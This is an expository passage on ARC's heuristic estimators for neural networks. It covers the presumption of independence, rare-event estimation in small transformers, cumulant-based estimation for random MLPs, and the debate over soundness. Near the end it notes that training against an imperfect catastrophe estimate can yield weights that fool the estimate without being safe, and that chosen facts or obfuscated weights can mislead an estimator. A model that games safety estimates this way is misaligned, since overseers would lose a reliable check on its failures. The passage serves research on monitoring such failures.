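Christiano and colleagues want to turn this kind of reasoning into a program, which they call a heuristic estimator. It takes a quantity and a set of arguments about that quantity and returns a best guess. Unlike a proof checker, which accepts only complete proofs, it always gives an answer, and a new argument can move that answer up or down. One of their examples is a small logic circuit with three random input bits. Treating all its gates as independent gives a 30/64 chance that it outputs 1. The real chance is 1/4 because two of the gates share an input, and adding an argument that accounts for the shared input should correct the estimate.

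### Why small errors usually cancel

Suppose an output contains n errors, each either +e or −e. At worst they all have the same sign, and their sum has size n·e. If they are independent and average zero, the sum is typically about e√n in size. This is because the square of the sum consists of n terms equal to e² and n(n − 1) products of two different errors. Independence makes each of those products zero on average, so the average square is n·e².

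With 10,000 errors of size 0.01, the total is 100 in the worst case and typically about 1 in size. Hoeffding's inequality also applies to such sums, and it shows that the chance of a total above 4 is at most about 0.03%.

When we sample inputs at random, our procedure makes the draws independent, so the inequality is a theorem about the result. But the errors inside a trained network come from its weights, and training could have related those errors in any number of ways, so their independence is only an assumption.

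Gross and colleagues suggest relaxing worst-case ablation to "typical-case heuristic guarantees" to avoid errors that grow from one matrix to the next. In the network they studied closely, assuming independence would have put the attention error about 30% too low, whereas the worst-case bound was about 50 times too high. Unlike a proof, which must rule out every way the errors could reinforce each other, a heuristic estimate only has to account for the known ways.

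An estimate that is too low can't serve as an upper bound. A certificate that used it could count lists as correct when the network gets them wrong, so its result would no longer be a guaranteed lower bound on the accuracy.

Estimating performance without a sound proof still requires understanding the network. In the networks for modular addition, each neuron's output phase is twice its input phase. If an estimator treated the two phases as unrelated, the neurons' contributions would appear to cancel, and the estimated accuracy would be near 1/59, or 1.7%, for networks that answer every pair correctly. Ignoring a dependence could also overestimate performance. If a failure requires two rare conditions that training has made occur together, multiplying their probabilities makes the failure look far rarer than it is.

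### Estimating rare outputs of language models

Wu and Hilton have since tested such estimates at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Christiano and colleagues wrote their proposal. They used three transformers with one, two and four layers, each with a width of 512 and a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. They fed the models random sequences from eight distributions, such as hexadecimal strings or English words in random order, and asked how often a particular token would have the largest logit.

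The true frequencies came from running each model on 2³² sequences (about 4.3 billion) from each distribution. The 256 tokens then chosen for the test had probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method could use only 2¹⁶ (65,536) runs, so plain sampling would usually not produce the chosen token even once.

Two of the methods use importance sampling. They search for inputs that favour the token, draw those more often and correct for it afterwards. Another method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, relies on the presumption of independence:

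1. Run the model on n random inputs and record the last activation vector for each.
2. Split every vector into two parts that are uncorrelated across the sample.
3. Treat the parts as independent and combine each first part with each second part, which gives n² artificial vectors.
4. Report the share of these vectors that would produce the token.

A set of 2¹⁶ runs gives 2³² combinations, enough in principle to detect an event with a probability of 10⁻⁹. Sorting the parts avoids checking the combinations one at a time.

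Both importance-sampling methods beat the decomposition overall. The decomposition beat a simple method based on fitting a bell curve, which was barely better than guessing the same number for every token. The comparison somewhat overstates how accurate all these methods are, because Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's output with a formula they had fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens, and nobody would have those probabilities in practice.

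They remain interested in methods like the decomposition because importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the event. Their example of where this fails is a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function whose outputs look random. Finding an input that gives a chosen output is infeasible, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate by treating the function as random.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that the uncorrelated parts of the decomposition need not be independent. For example, if X is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, then X and X² are uncorrelated, even though X determines X². The method's estimates can therefore be biased when activations don't follow a normal distribution.

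### Estimating an average from the weights alone

In 2025 ARC adopted the more concrete goal of doing at least as well as sampling with the same amount of computation. ARC's *Competing with sampling* illustrates the possible gain with a detector that flags an output as catastrophic only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸. Sampling the conditions separately takes about three million runs, compared with about 10¹⁸ for sampling the catastrophe directly.

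ARC conjectures that an estimator can match sampling for every type of network, given a suitable explanation of the weights. The explanation may be about as long as the list of weights and doesn't have to be understandable to people. The estimator must be "mechanistic", which roughly means that it never assumes untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose a network's structure suggests an average output of 0, but the output is 1 on all 100 inputs tested, out of 2ⁿ possible inputs. Sampling would give an estimate of 1, while a mechanistic estimator would give 100/2ⁿ. The simple certificate that runs the network on a fraction of the inputs is similar, except that it counts each unchecked input as wrong instead of giving it a default value (0 in this example).

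*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) reached this goal for networks with random weights, ReLU layers of equal width, and normally distributed inputs.

One can calculate the average output of a single ReLU neuron without running it on any inputs. For example, if the neuron has weights of 3 and 4 and its two inputs are independent and normal, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then the weighted sum is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation √(3² + 4²) = 5. The ReLU of that sum averages 5/√(2π), or about 1.99.

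The inputs to the next layer are no longer normal or independent, so the algorithm summarizes their distribution with means, covariances and higher-order cumulants, which it passes from layer to layer. Higher-order cumulants describe correlations among three or more values and are zero for a normal distribution. Tracking more of them takes more computation but usually gives a better estimate.

Wu and colleagues checked the heuristic estimates against 2³⁴ samples on networks of width 256. The best versions were around 1,000 times as efficient as sampling for two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times as efficient for four. With eight hidden layers, the estimates became less efficient than sampling once they tracked fourth-order cumulants.

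The method did especially well on rare events. Using about as many FLOPs as sampling 5,695 inputs, it estimated probabilities of around two in a million with a relative error under 30%. A sample of that size would almost always contain no such event. These comparisons count FLOPs, but ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* notes that the algorithms often take longer to run than sampling because nobody has seriously optimised them for the hardware.

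For a fixed depth, the algorithm provably reaches a mean squared error of order ε² in O(n/ε²) steps, where n is now the width, while sampling needs O(n²/ε²). The proof covers polynomial activation functions, not ReLU, and requires ε to be small but not too small. The error is averaged over random weights, so the theorem doesn't bound the error for any one network, whereas the Q of a certificate holds for every setting of the weights.

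Trained weights are far from random, and ARC says the method would need to change for trained networks, where particular high-order correlations can become important. ARC proposes following the network through training and recording which correlations to track. By the end of 2025 it had partial results for networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the output weights are trained. Deeper trained networks remain an open problem.

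### The dispute over soundness

One objection to heuristic estimates is that nobody has defined what makes them correct. Christiano and colleagues list six properties an estimator should have, but they knew of no estimator with all six. For example, its estimate for a sum should equal the sum of its estimates for the terms, and irrelevant arguments shouldn't change its answer. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) develops a further requirement, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If it can calculate that its estimates for some kind of network are 0.05 too high on average, it should already have lowered them. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an ARC researcher admits that "mechanistic" has no clear definition either, and that a mechanistic estimate can be terrible if its assumptions are false.

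ARC judges heuristic estimates by their accuracy in practice. Its *AlgZoo* describes comparing their squared error with that of sampling, given the same amount of computation. This is reasonable for common events. Testing estimates for rare events requires knowing the true probabilities, and Wu and Hilton needed billions of runs per model to check probabilities down to 10⁻⁹. The estimates would be most useful for even rarer events, but there is hardly any way to test them there.

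Estimates can also be wrong even when they assign a very high probability. Heuristic reasoning of the kind used for primes predicts with probability 1 that a³ + b³ = c³ has solutions in positive whole numbers. It has none, because of an algebraic relation between solutions that the heuristic misses. Similar reasoning did better on a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴, for which it predicts infinitely many solutions. Euler conjectured in 1769 that there were none, and a mathematician showed in 1988 that he was wrong.

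ARC replies that when a heuristic fails there is always a structural reason, which an estimator could take into account once somebody points it out. The cubic equation fits this view, but until someone finds the reason, the wrong estimate looks just like a right one.

A true argument can make a heuristic estimate less accurate. Suppose A, B and C are each either 1 or −1, and we estimate their sum as 0. A proof that A is 1 raises the estimate to 1, but if B and C are both −1, the sum is −1 and the new estimate is further off. Someone who chooses which facts to present can therefore push the estimate in the direction they want. This can't happen with sound lower bounds, because we can keep the highest one.

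The two approaches also differ in how much they rely on the explanation being correct. In the work on group networks, C had to return a valid bound whatever the string of interpretations contained. ARC doesn't require its estimator to verify the explanation. Training might try many random networks and keep one whose average output is unusually high by luck. A program that monitored the training could report this but couldn't give a short proof of it. ARC thinks requiring verification would multiply the estimator's running time by the number of weights, which it considers too slow in practice.

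ARC also proposes to deal with obfuscation by tracking how the network was trained. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so that its finished code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled this way, a certificate would give a low bound, but an estimator given only the weights might produce a wrong estimate with high confidence.

For me the best argument for soundness concerns what developers would do with the number.

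ARC hopes to train models to lower the estimated probability of a catastrophe, and Wu and colleagues have already trained a very small network on such estimates. Training against an imperfect estimate can produce weights for which the estimate is wrong, instead of weights that are safe. A sound lower bound on accuracy can't fail in this way, because if training raises the bound to 0.99, the accuracy is at least 0.99. ARC recognises the problem and wants an estimator that stays accurate when models are trained against it, but it doesn't have one yet.

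The argument against requiring soundness is that useful sound bounds exist only for very small networks. Christiano and colleagues expect formal proof to be impossible for many questions in modern machine learning. If they are right, the alternative to a heuristic estimate for a large model is sampling, which doesn't help with very rare failures. In *returning to arc*, ARC's executive director calls its research agenda "an ambitious bet".
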